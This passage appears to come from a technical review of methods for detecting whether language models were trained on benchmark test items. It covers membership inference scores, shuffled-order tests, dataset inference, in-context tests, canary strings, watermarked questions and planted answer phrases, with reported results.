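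The two parts of the Pile's split overlap, and removing the overlap can make them differ. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison using Pythia, whose developers published the order of the training data and saved copies of the models during training. It uses the copies saved at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, and treats text from before that step as seen and later text as unseen. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups should differ only in whether the model had trained on them. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected if the groups are alike.

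In this comparison, six published methods, including plain loss, zlib, Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly better than chance. At a threshold that should flag 1% of unseen texts, Min-K%++ flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of seen texts. If it performed this way on a benchmark with 200 exposed items and 800 clean ones, it would flag two or three exposed items and about eight clean ones.

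*Gap-K%* (2026) introduces a newer score and tests it on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, the test set that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. An improvement on WikiMIA is weak evidence, for the reasons above. The older scores haven't done especially well in recent comparisons. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++ had average AUCs between 0.56 and 0.63 over five models on texts of various lengths.

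### How strong the signal can be

The failures could mean that the scores are too crude or that pretraining leaves almost no trace to find. To separate these explanations, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a much stronger and more expensive method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). They trained 128 reference models for each attack, each on a random half of a large pool of web text. For any text x, roughly half of the reference models had seen it and half had not. LiRA then asks which group the loss of the model under test resembles more:

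Λ(x) = p(loss | models that saw x) / p(loss | models that did not see x)

A ratio above 1 suggests exposure. AuthentiCT applies similar logic to DNA, comparing each fragment with a model of ancient DNA and a model of modern DNA.

LiRA did find a signal, with an AUC of 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained for one pass over their data, with the amount of data scaled to model size. This suggests that methods that need less computation miss some of the signal, but also that there is little to find after a single pass. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for weaker methods in this setting. Even LiRA's answers for individual texts were unstable, and many could flip if the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order.

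LiRA is impractical for a leading commercial model because a tester would need to train many models of similar size on similar data. Wang and colleagues left LiRA out of their comparison because of the cost.

### Repetition, model size and timing

Repetition makes exposure much easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full dataset, LiRA had an AUC of 0.620. Training on half of the data twice instead, which kept the total amount of training the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

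Repetition also helps the cheaper scores, but it takes a lot of it. Meeus and colleagues tested them on artificial passages that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The unseen passages came from the same generator. These are the AUCs for passages that appeared 10, 100 or 1,000 times:

| Score | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
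|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.509 | 0.538 | 0.592 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.626 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.599 |
| Reference model (LLaMA-2) | 0.542 | 0.617 | 0.704 |

The word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.543 on these passages, so none of the four results for 10 copies is convincing. A popular benchmark question may well appear on hundreds of web pages, but developers usually try to remove duplicates before training.

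Larger models tend to retain more when the amount of training data stays the same. Hayes and colleagues trained models of several sizes on about 8.3 million texts each, and LiRA identified more of the training texts as the models grew. When they increased the data along with model size, as developers normally do, the pattern disappeared. The AUC was 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the one with about a billion parameters. Exposure is therefore not necessarily easy to detect in a very large model.

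Detection also depends on training settings and on when a text appears in training. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to detect than earlier ones, probably because the model had less time to forget them. Longer texts also tended to be easier to detect, so memorization may be harder to detect in benchmarks made up of short questions.

Shi and colleagues inserted 200 items from each of several benchmarks into 27 million tokens of ordinary text, held back 200 others from each, and trained LLaMA-7B on the mixture for one pass. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.91, which fell to 0.64 when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was one tenth as high. At the higher rate, plain perplexity averaged an AUC of 0.84 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.86 for Min-K% Prob and 0.68 for zlib. When exposure to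 an item strongly affects the model, the corrections to perplexity may add little or even make detection worse.

This experiment is closer to a short round of further training than to full pretraining, where 27 million tokens would be a tiny fraction of the data. But some contamination probably does happen this way, late in training and on a small, carefully chosen dataset. As Shi and colleagues added more ordinary text to the mixture, the benchmark items became easier to detect, perhaps because they stood out more, whereas news articles mixed with other news articles became harder to detect. This is another reason why benchmark items might be easier to detect than ordinary web text. Reinforcement learning after the exposure may weaken the signal, and these models had not gone through it.

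### Detecting exposure without finding memorized text

Even when a tester correctly detects that a text was in the training data, they learn little about what the model can do with it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to have been in one model's training data, of which 713 had been. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. For the training text that was easiest to extract, a tester would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the continuation at least once.

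The model's probabilities had shifted enough for LiRA to detect, but not enough for the model to reproduce the text in practice. A shift that small might not help a model answer a benchmark question at all. A model could also learn an answer from a reworded copy without assigning a higher probability to the original wording.

Token probabilities on a single item are usually weak evidence that the model saw the item in training, and weaker evidence that its score is inflated. Testing a whole benchmark can give stronger evidence, because *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows that weak differences on single items can add up over many items.

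## Statistical tests on a whole benchmark

A score that barely separates seen from unseen items can still reveal exposure when a tester averages it over a whole benchmark. Random variation between items mostly cancels in an average, while a consistent shift does not. Suppose that a score has a standard deviation of 1 and that exposure raises it by 0.1 on average. For a single item this is nearly worthless, with an AUC of about 0.53. Now the tester compares the average over n benchmark items with the average over n items that the model has never seen. The difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n), so the expected test statistic is

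z = 0.1 / √(2/n) = 0.1 × √(n/2)

With 1,000 items on each side, z is about 2.2. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unexposed benchmarks would then detect the exposure about 72% of the time.

That calculation assumes the model was trained on every item. If it was trained on only a fifth of them (α = 0.2), the average shift falls to 0.02, z to about 0.45 and power to about 12%. To bring z back to 2.2, the tester would need 25,000 items on each side, and few benchmarks are that large.

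Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured the effect of pooling on Pythia 6.9B, using texts from the Pile. These are the AUCs for three sources:

| Unit of text | arXiv | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

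The arXiv papers average about 15,000 tokens each, so 500 of them contain far more text than most benchmarks. Pooling also needs some signal in the individual texts. When the AUC for paragraphs was 0.51, the AUC for collections was between 0.5 and 0.65, and pooling did not help on GitHub files. Exposure during fine-tuning was much easier to detect. For a model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets, the AUC was 0.79 for single questions and 0.99 for sets of only 20.

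Pooling amplifies every consistent difference, whether or not exposure caused it. If the benchmark items are a little easier to predict than the comparison items, z grows with n just as it would with exposure. A tester who counts twenty rewordings of a question as twenty items will also overstate n and get a p-value that is too low, so Shihab and colleagues treat all the measurements from one item as a single outcome.

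The main difficulty is therefore finding a fair comparison for the benchmark. Researchers have tried shuffled copies of the benchmark, separate control sets, and the model's own predictions with and without extra context.

### Shuffling the items

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled copies. Their test assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the benchmark's makers published it. If so, a model that never saw the file should assign the published order a higher probability only by chance. Training on the file may teach a model that question 18 follows question 17, and it will then assign question 18 a higher probability when question 17 comes just before it.

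The tester joins the items into one long text in the published order and computes its log-likelihood, then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If five score at least as high, p = 6/100 = 0.06. The formula adds 1 because the published order is itself one of the 100 orders. If the model has not been exposed to the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 1% chance of ranking first.

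This version is expensive when the tester wants a very small p-value, since 99 shuffles can never give less than 0.01. It also requires the published order to beat nearly all the shuffles, and a model may happen to like some of them for other reasons, such as placing two near-identical items side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to cut the benchmark into consecutive blocks, or shards, and shuffle only within each shard. For shard i they compute

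sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. Suppose a tester cuts 1,000 items into 50 shards of 20, and the differences have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 6. The standard error is 6/√50, or about 0.85, which gives t ≈ 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.01.

The simple version's false-positive guarantee requires only that the items be exchangeable. The sharded version assumes that the items are independent draws from the same source, and its p-values are approximate but become more accurate as the number of shards grows. Oren and colleagues got the best results with about 10 to 20 shards. With more shards, each contained too few items for their order to affect the model's probabilities much.

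To measure the test's power, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items. They shuffled each set once before planting it, which guaranteed exchangeability. The sharded test detected all seven sets planted 10 or more times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but missed all three planted once. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four copies.

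### When the published order is not arbitrary

Oren and colleagues also tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The strongest evidence was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With about 30 comparisons, there is roughly a 3% chance that at least one p-value would be that low by luck, and the researchers treat the result as borderline.

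Their most useful check was a negative control, BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, which could not have included the benchmarks. MMLU consists of 57 files, and on 14 of them the test flagged either BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The questions in those files were probably not in arbitrary order. A file might keep questions about the same passage together, and any competent model predicts the second such question better when it follows the first. Oren and colleagues dropped the 14 files and combined the p-values for the others, which gave 0.014 for LLaMA 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They regard these values as only suggestive, because they had looked at test results to choose which files to drop.

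*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, reports far more contamination. It applied the order test to models with about 7 billion parameters and found p-values below 0.001 for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma on several benchmarks. Only the base version of Gemma was not flagged. This is some evidence that the order of the files alone did not cause the flags, though one unflagged model is a weak control.

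*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) shows how much a control can change the conclusion. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002, but so did BLIP-2, an older general model with no documented medical training. Xu and colleagues attributed the result to the file grouping questions by source slide, and withdrew the finding. On another benchmark, SLAKE, Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005 while BLIP-2 had 0.31, so they kept that finding.

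Xu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, where all five of the newer models had p-values below 0.003 and BLIP-2 had 1.000. A p-value of 1.000 means that practically every shuffle scored at least as high as the published order. If the order were arbitrary, that would be as rare as a p-value of 0.000. Unless most of the scores were tied, the order of the file affected BLIP-2 too, in the opposite direction. This makes BLIP-2 a poor control for this benchmark, although Xu and colleagues take its p-value to mean that it is uncontaminated.

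### What the order test can miss

The order test requires the model's log-likelihood for text that the tester supplies, but not the model's weights. Oren and colleagues call this black-box access, although it is closer to what Cheng and colleagues call gray-box access.

If the published order was arbitrary, a low p-value is strong evidence that the model trained on the benchmark file in that order. It doesn't show whether the file included the answers or how much this training raised the score.

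A high p-value is much weaker evidence that a model didn't train on the benchmark, because the model can train on every item without encountering the published order. If a developer shuffles the items or stores each one as a separate document, as is common in fine-tuning, the model can't learn that order. The same is true when the items reach the training data one at a time from forum posts, or when the model trains on a benchmark's source material, as Grok 4.5 did with Cursor's codebase.

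### Comparing the benchmark with a control set

LLM Dataset Inference does not depend on order. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, compare the suspect dataset with a control set of similar texts that the model cannot have seen. They use 52 scores, including perplexity, Min-K% Prob, zlib ratios, and comparisons with altered copies and reference models. The procedure has four steps:

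1. The tester divides both the benchmark and the control set at random into halves A and B, and computes the 52 scores for every item.
2. Using the A halves, the tester fits a linear model that predicts from the scores whether an item belongs to the benchmark (labelled 0) or the control set (labelled 1).
3. The linear model then gives each item in the B halves a single number, and a t-test checks whether the benchmark's numbers are lower on average.
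4. The tester repeats this with ten random divisions and combines the p-values.

Maini and colleagues let the linear model choose the weights because no single score worked everywhere. On the Pile, a score based on replacing words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers but worse than chance on biomedical abstracts. With 52 weights to adjust, the linear model will find some pattern in the A halves, even if only by chance. Only a pattern that reflects exposure should remain in the B halves.

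Maini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile, with 1,000 texts from the training split and 1,000 from the validation split. For the largest model, every p-value was below their threshold of 0.1, many below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Larger models were easier to test, and so were models whose training data still contained duplicates.

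There were no false positives when they compared two halves of the validation split with each other, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. They combined the ten p-values as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

which is very strict. Ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40. Random halves of one split should also be alike by construction, so the check could not show whether the training and validation splits differ in some way other than exposure.

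### Why a good control set is hard to find

If the texts in the control set differ from the benchmark's in date or style, as the two groups in WikiMIA did, that difference can produce a false sign of exposure. Only randomly dividing the items before training rules this out exactly, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. A benchmark's makers could do this by publishing a random part of their items and keeping the rest private. Most existing benchmarks have no private items set aside in this way, and newly written substitutes may differ from the originals in topic, style or difficulty.

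Even random division can produce a false positive if the tester counts passages instead of the posts they come from. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger and divided them at random. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of the posts, then applied LLM Dataset Inference to others it had not been trained on. The test wrongly reported exposure every time, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took ten or more.

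Zhao and colleagues blame small differences in topic between the two groups of posts. The number of passages probably made this worse, because the t-test treats 25 passages from the same post as 25 independent pieces of evidence, even though they share a subject and vocabulary. Benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage could have the same problem.

If the control set is sound, a low p-value is evidence that the model trained on at least a substantial part of the benchmark, though the test does not identify which items the model saw. If the control set is not sound, a low p-value shows only that one set of texts is more predictable to the model than the other.

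The standard method also needs token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't, for testers who can fine-tune a model but see only its text output. They fine-tune it on part of the suspect dataset and measure how much its answers change on the rest, since the change tends to be larger for data the model has already seen. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes another method that needs only text output, but it fails when the model trained on fewer than half of the items.

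### Generating the control set

Because real control sets are scarce, Zhao and colleagues generate one. They cut the suspect documents into sequences of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a separate model, Llama 3 8B, on most of them. They split each remaining sequence in two and have this model write a new ending for the first part. The original endings become the suspect set and the generated endings become the control set. Both endings in a pair follow the same opening, so they should be similar in subject and style.

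This worked much better than asking GPT-4 for paraphrases. A small text classifier distinguished the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". For the generated endings, the AUC was only 0.52.

Some difference between human and generated text remains, so Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's scores for it, such as perplexity and Min-K% Prob. The scores should add little unless the model was trained on the originals, in which case the second classifier should do better. A t-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

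Generated text tends to be simpler than human text and therefore has lower perplexity, whereas exposure would lower the perplexity of the human text. A classifier that can use the scores in either direction could produce a false positive from this difference. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by allowing only positive weights, so a score can count towards exposure only when the original endings look more familiar to the model than the generated ones.

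For the blog posts that the model had seen, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556, with a p-value of 0.01. For unseen posts, it rose only from 0.538 to 0.539, with a p-value of 0.13. At a threshold of 0.05, the method also gave the right answer for both seen and unseen texts in all 16 tested parts of the Pile. However, four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used.

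This variant does not need a real control set, but it assumes that the text classifier finds every difference in the text that could affect the scores. If the assumption holds, a low p-value indicates exposure to the originals. The assumption is demanding because the classifier is small and trained on about 2,000 short passages, while the suspect model may be far better at recognizing natural writing. The generator also needs plenty of text to learn from, and *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) found in its trials that benchmark-sized datasets did not provide enough.

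### Putting other items in the prompt

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, needs no control set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how the model's confidence in an item changes when another item from the same benchmark comes before it. For each item x they compute

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone

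The calculation excludes the first ten tokens of x, where the jump from one text to another could distort the result. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative, meaning that the model's confidence falls when another item comes first. Suppose one question's average log-probability rises from −1.20 to −1.05 when another question precedes it, while a second question's falls from −0.40 to −0.46. Only the second counts towards the score. If confidence falls for 870 of 1,000 items, the score is 87%.

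An extra item usually improves a model's predictions on unfamiliar data because it indicates what kind of text will follow. After one school maths problem, a model can better predict the length, vocabulary and layout of the next. A model that has trained heavily on such problems already predicts these features well, so the extra item helps little. It may even make the predictions worse by interfering with the memorized sequence of words or suggesting continuations that belong to a different item.

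Zawalski and colleagues support this explanation by comparing extra context with extra training. As they added items to the prompt, Pythia's confidence rose on GSM8K, a set of maths problems it had not seen, and fell on the Pile, its training data. Fine-tuning at a suitable learning rate produced nearly the same curves. This suggests that context acts somewhat like a little more training, but exactly how context disrupts memorization is less clear.

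The CoDeC paper's main experiment covered 13 models with known training data. CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for zlib, 0.785 for Min-K% Prob and 0.757 for plain loss. These figures are for whole datasets rather than single items. The paper suggests treating CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning and scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination. A hundred items were enough for a stable score.

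The unseen datasets came from after the models' training cutoffs, so they were newer than the seen ones and often of a different type, much as with the texts in WikiMIA. A fine-tuning experiment partly answers this objection. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on individual datasets, some of them previously unseen, and the score rose above 90% each time. Each dataset stayed the same, so the training must have caused the rise.

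However, CoDeC scores can be high even for items that were not in the training data. A model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions left out of the fine-tuning. OLMo 7B's scores had nearly reached their final values by step 10,000 of 477,000, about 2% of the way through training, when the model could not yet have seen most of its training data. CoDeC therefore seems to detect familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular items.

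A high score supports the conclusion that the model has learned the benchmark's style and content unusually well. It may have learned them from the test items, a public training split, or synthetic questions in the same format. Zawalski and colleagues agree that a high score doesn't prove the benchmark was in the training data. They recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, including an older one that cannot have been trained on it, because very diverse datasets can score up to 60% even when the model was never trained on them.

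CoDeC needs token probabilities, and it assumes that the model continues its prompt as ordinary text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because post-training for chat and reasoning had made it tend to end the text and begin a reply instead of continuing it. Its confidence fell even when the preceding item was an exact copy of the one being tested.

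## Canary strings, watermarks and other planted markers

Adding something random to a benchmark before releasing it avoids much of the difficulty of finding a fair comparison. If the benchmark's author draws a random number from a billion possibilities, a model that never saw the number has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it. The test needs no control set because the random draw fixes the odds in advance.

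### The BIG-bench canary

The best-known planted marker is the GUID (globally unique identifier) in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models released in 2022. This GUID is a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits with more than 10³⁶ possible values, so nobody will produce the same one by accident.

The string was originally meant for filtering training data. According to the LessWrong post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, BIG-bench's tasks and any discussion of them were supposed to contain it, so that developers could find those documents and exclude them from training. Developers can do this without a copy of the benchmark. A canary in Cursor's codebase might have kept the snapshot out of Grok 4.5's training data, if anyone had searched the data for it. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries so that a filter for the original would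 catch them too.

The canary string's second purpose was to test whether a model had trained on text containing it. If a model can produce the string without looking it up, its training data almost certainly included such text. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards up to 15 points for including a GUID or encrypting the items, and up to 15 more for a task that checks whether a model trained on the benchmark.

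### Asking for the string

The simplest test is to turn off web search and ask the model for the canary. This needs only text output, but the tester has to decide what counts as a match. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, looks first for an exact copy of its canary, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then slides a window of the canary's length along the model's output and computes

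similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn the window into the canary) / (length of the canary)

Fuzzy matching catches copies with a character or two wrong, but the first 22 of the canary's 28 characters are only the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model could produce these without having seen the canary, and its output would have a similarity of 22/28, or 0.79, even if the other six characters were all wrong. A fuzzy match is therefore convincing only if the threshold is well above 0.79.

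### Comparing the string with random alternatives

A tester with access to token probabilities can also check whether the model gives the canary a higher probability than other random strings in the same format. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure for this, which they called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The candidates are all the strings the author could have drawn, and the canary's rank is its position when the tester sorts them from most to least probable. With a billion candidates, a canary that ranks first has an exposure of log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits. One that ranks 1,000th has about 20 bits, and one in the middle of the list has 1 bit.

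The name "exposure" is confusing here because the word otherwise means that a model was trained on an item. A canary can have an exposure score near zero even if the model was trained on it.

The score converts to a p-value. If the model never saw the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of scoring at least e bits is 2⁻ᵉ, or about one in 1,000 for 10 bits.

Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Of the billion possible nine-digit endings, the model gave the true one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But a tester who had asked the model to finish the sentence would have missed this, because the most likely first digit was 0 rather than 2. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries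 in fine-tuning data, measures how a canary's probability ranks among the alternatives separately from whether the model reproduces it.

There are too many possible GUIDs to rank them all, so the test compares the canary with a random sample. If the model assigns the canary a higher probability than each of 9,999 random GUIDs, the p-value is 1/10,000.

### When the string does not appear

Rare canaries may leave no trace. Carlini and colleagues planted random word sequences in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's model for completing sentences in emails. They used between 1 and 10,000 copies and trained on about a billion sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure scores, and even 10,000 copies gave a score of only 10 bits. By contrast, a small translation model completely memorized a canary that appeared four times among 100,000 sentence pairs. Training settings also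 affected memorization. With five copies of a canary, some versions of a third model memorized it fully, while others that predicted ordinary text about as well memorized much less.

These models were small and of an older design, so the numbers don't carry over to current ones. Newer models probably also have difficulty learning a string from a few copies, since single texts leave only weak traces in them.

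Benchmark questions can reach the training data without the canary string. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that benchmark authors use canaries inconsistently, copies of the tasks elsewhere may lack them, and anyone can remove them. Many benchmarks also draw on older material that never had a canary. A model that fails to produce the string may therefore still have trained on every question.

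### Models that reproduced the BIG-bench canary

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all produce the BIG-bench canary. The last two came out in November 2025.

Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company does not filter by canary and instead searches its training data for the text of benchmark questions, which explains Gemini's case. The LessWrong post argues that this is weaker than filtering by canary because Google's data will still include benchmarks that nobody thought to search for, as well as blog posts that carry a canary and show a model working through test problems. The data may also include experts discussing the answer to a particular question, such as one about hummingbirds.

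Orr replied that Google's method is stronger because it should catch the hummingbird question and the worked solutions with or without a canary. He conceded that it is surely imperfect but said he would use both filters if it were up to him. In *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Zvi Mowshowitz also favours using both, because any document with the string might contain something relevant to a test.

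Using both seems better, because searching for question text misses benchmarks that aren't on the list and discussions that never quote the question, and searching for the canary misses copies that have lost it. The canary filter would also remove some harmless articles about evaluation, but that is a small loss. If a developer could use only one, Orr is probably right that matching the questions protects scores better, at least for the well-known benchmarks that companies report.

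Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain because Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. Some copies of the string evidently got through. Odd formatting may have broken up the string, since Anthropic notes that unusual formatting let some evaluation documents past its filters, but the company has not given a cause.

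### What reproducing the string proves

Reproducing the string is very strong evidence that the training data included some document containing it, but much weaker evidence that the document contained test questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may quote a canary without the tasks it protects. The BIG-bench string now appears in blog posts about AI evaluation and inside other benchmarks' canaries, so a model could learn it without training on a BIG-bench file.

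Gemini 3 Pro could have learned the canary string from an article about canaries, even if Google had removed every benchmark question from its training data. Conversely, Anthropic found that reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, had stayed in Claude Opus 4.5's training data along with solutions, despite its filters. Anthropic recommends attaching canaries both to benchmarks and to the answers that models generate when taking them.

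The inference is weaker still because the same string may appear in hundreds of files, while a particular question appears in only one. A model can easily learn the string from those copies and retain nothing usable from the question. A canary unique to one benchmark and quoted nowhere else would be better evidence of contamination, but it still would not show how much the score had risen.

### Watermarking the questions

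A canary is easy to lose because it is separate from the questions. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, put the marker into the wording of the questions. Before release, the benchmark's author has a language model reword each question. For each token the model generates, a program combines a secret key with the previous two tokens to pick a pseudo-random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then adds a constant δ to the scores of the green tokens before the model turns the scores into probabilities.

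With δ = 4, this multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by e⁴, or about 55. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 98%. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9% because nothing else fits, a green alternative rises only from 0.1% to about 5%. The watermark therefore works best where the text could continue in several good ways. Code and mathematics leave less choice, so they are harder to watermark.

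One question asked what determines an object's acceleration besides its mass. With δ = 4, it became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" Of the tokens in this version, 73% were green, compared with 47% when the same model reworded the question without a watermark.

To test a model, the author feeds it the reworded questions and records its most likely token at each position. The author then uses the key to count how many of these predictions are green. Although most of the tokens in the questions are green, an unexposed model should pick green only about half the time, because it predicts from the earlier tokens alone and the green list for the next position is effectively random. A model that trained on the questions has learned some of their word choices, so its predictions will be green slightly more often.

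For N predictions of which s are green, the p-value is the chance of getting at least s heads in N tosses of a fair coin:

p = Σᵢ C(N, i) / 2ᴺ, with i running from s to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N predictions. The coin-toss model requires independent predictions, so the test counts each combination of preceding tokens and predicted token only once.

In one experiment, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. That is about 1,400 more than half, and the standard deviation is √47,000/2, or about 108. The excess is 13 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻³⁹.

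The probability that a model did not train on the benchmark depends partly on how likely contamination was to begin with, so Sander and colleagues are mistaken when they describe the p-value as an upper bound on that probability.

### How well the watermark worked

Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens. During the middle half of training, they replaced 0, 4, 8 or 16 of the ordinary batches with batches of watermarked questions and answers from three benchmarks. They measured accuracy with a different question format from the one used in training. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, and the p-value:

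| Contaminated batches | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3, p = 0.001 | +3.1, p = 0.06 | +5.1, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5, p = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9, p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5, p < 10⁻¹² |

The test did not detect the smallest gain, which was on ARC-Challenge, at the usual threshold of 0.05. ARC-Challenge is also the shortest of the three benchmarks, with 64,000 tokens compared with 325,000 for the MMLU sample, so the test has fewer tokens to count.

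The p-values followed the gain in score more closely than they followed the number of contaminated batches. Models with 1 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters needed 4, 8 and 16 batches respectively to gain about 6 points on MMLU, and all three then had p-values near 10⁻⁵. This is useful because most signs of exposure reveal little about how much a score is inflated. The pattern may not hold outside this experiment, where the questions always came with their answers. A model trained on the questions alone could learn the watermark while its score rose very little.

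The training runs were also tiny by current standards. A few copies of a benchmark among trillions of tokens would probably leave a fainter watermark, though they would probably also raise the score less.

A positive result is more specific evidence of training on the benchmark than low perplexity is, because the watermark appears only in the reworded benchmark and text derived from it, not in the benchmark's source material, such as a Wikipedia passage.

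However, rewording questions to add a watermark can change the test. Three Llama models kept the same ranking on ARC-Easy and had similar scores at every watermark strength. But on the MMLU sample, the smallest model's score rose from 38% to 42%. The same thing happened when the questions were reworded without a watermark, so the rewording caused the increase. Some questions also stopped making sense, and Sander and colleagues suggest having people check the reworded versions.

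### Questions with random answers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for testers who see only a model's answers, named after the dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. The developer of a multiple-choice benchmark chooses several short phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and adds each to a different group of questions. For each phrase, the developer draws one answer letter at random and lists it as correct for the whole group, whatever the real answers are. The developer then mixes these questions into the benchmark.

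A model that trains on the file may learn to give the listed letter whenever it sees the phrase. To check, the tester finds the model's most common answer for each phrase and counts how many match the letters the author drew.

With ten answer options, an unexposed model has a one-in-ten chance of matching on each phrase. This is true even of a model that always answers A, because the author drew each letter independently. With eight phrases, the chance of at least six matches is

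C(8,6) × 0.1⁶ × 0.9² + C(8,7) × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.0000234

or about 0.0023%. A single phrase would be far less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues tried one phrase on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, two of the five models matched it before any training on the altered file.

They then fine-tuned the five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for one pass over the altered benchmark. With eight phrases, four of the models matched all eight letters and the fifth matched seven. The probability of matching at least seven by chance is 0.000073%. Before fine-tuning, no model had matched more than one.

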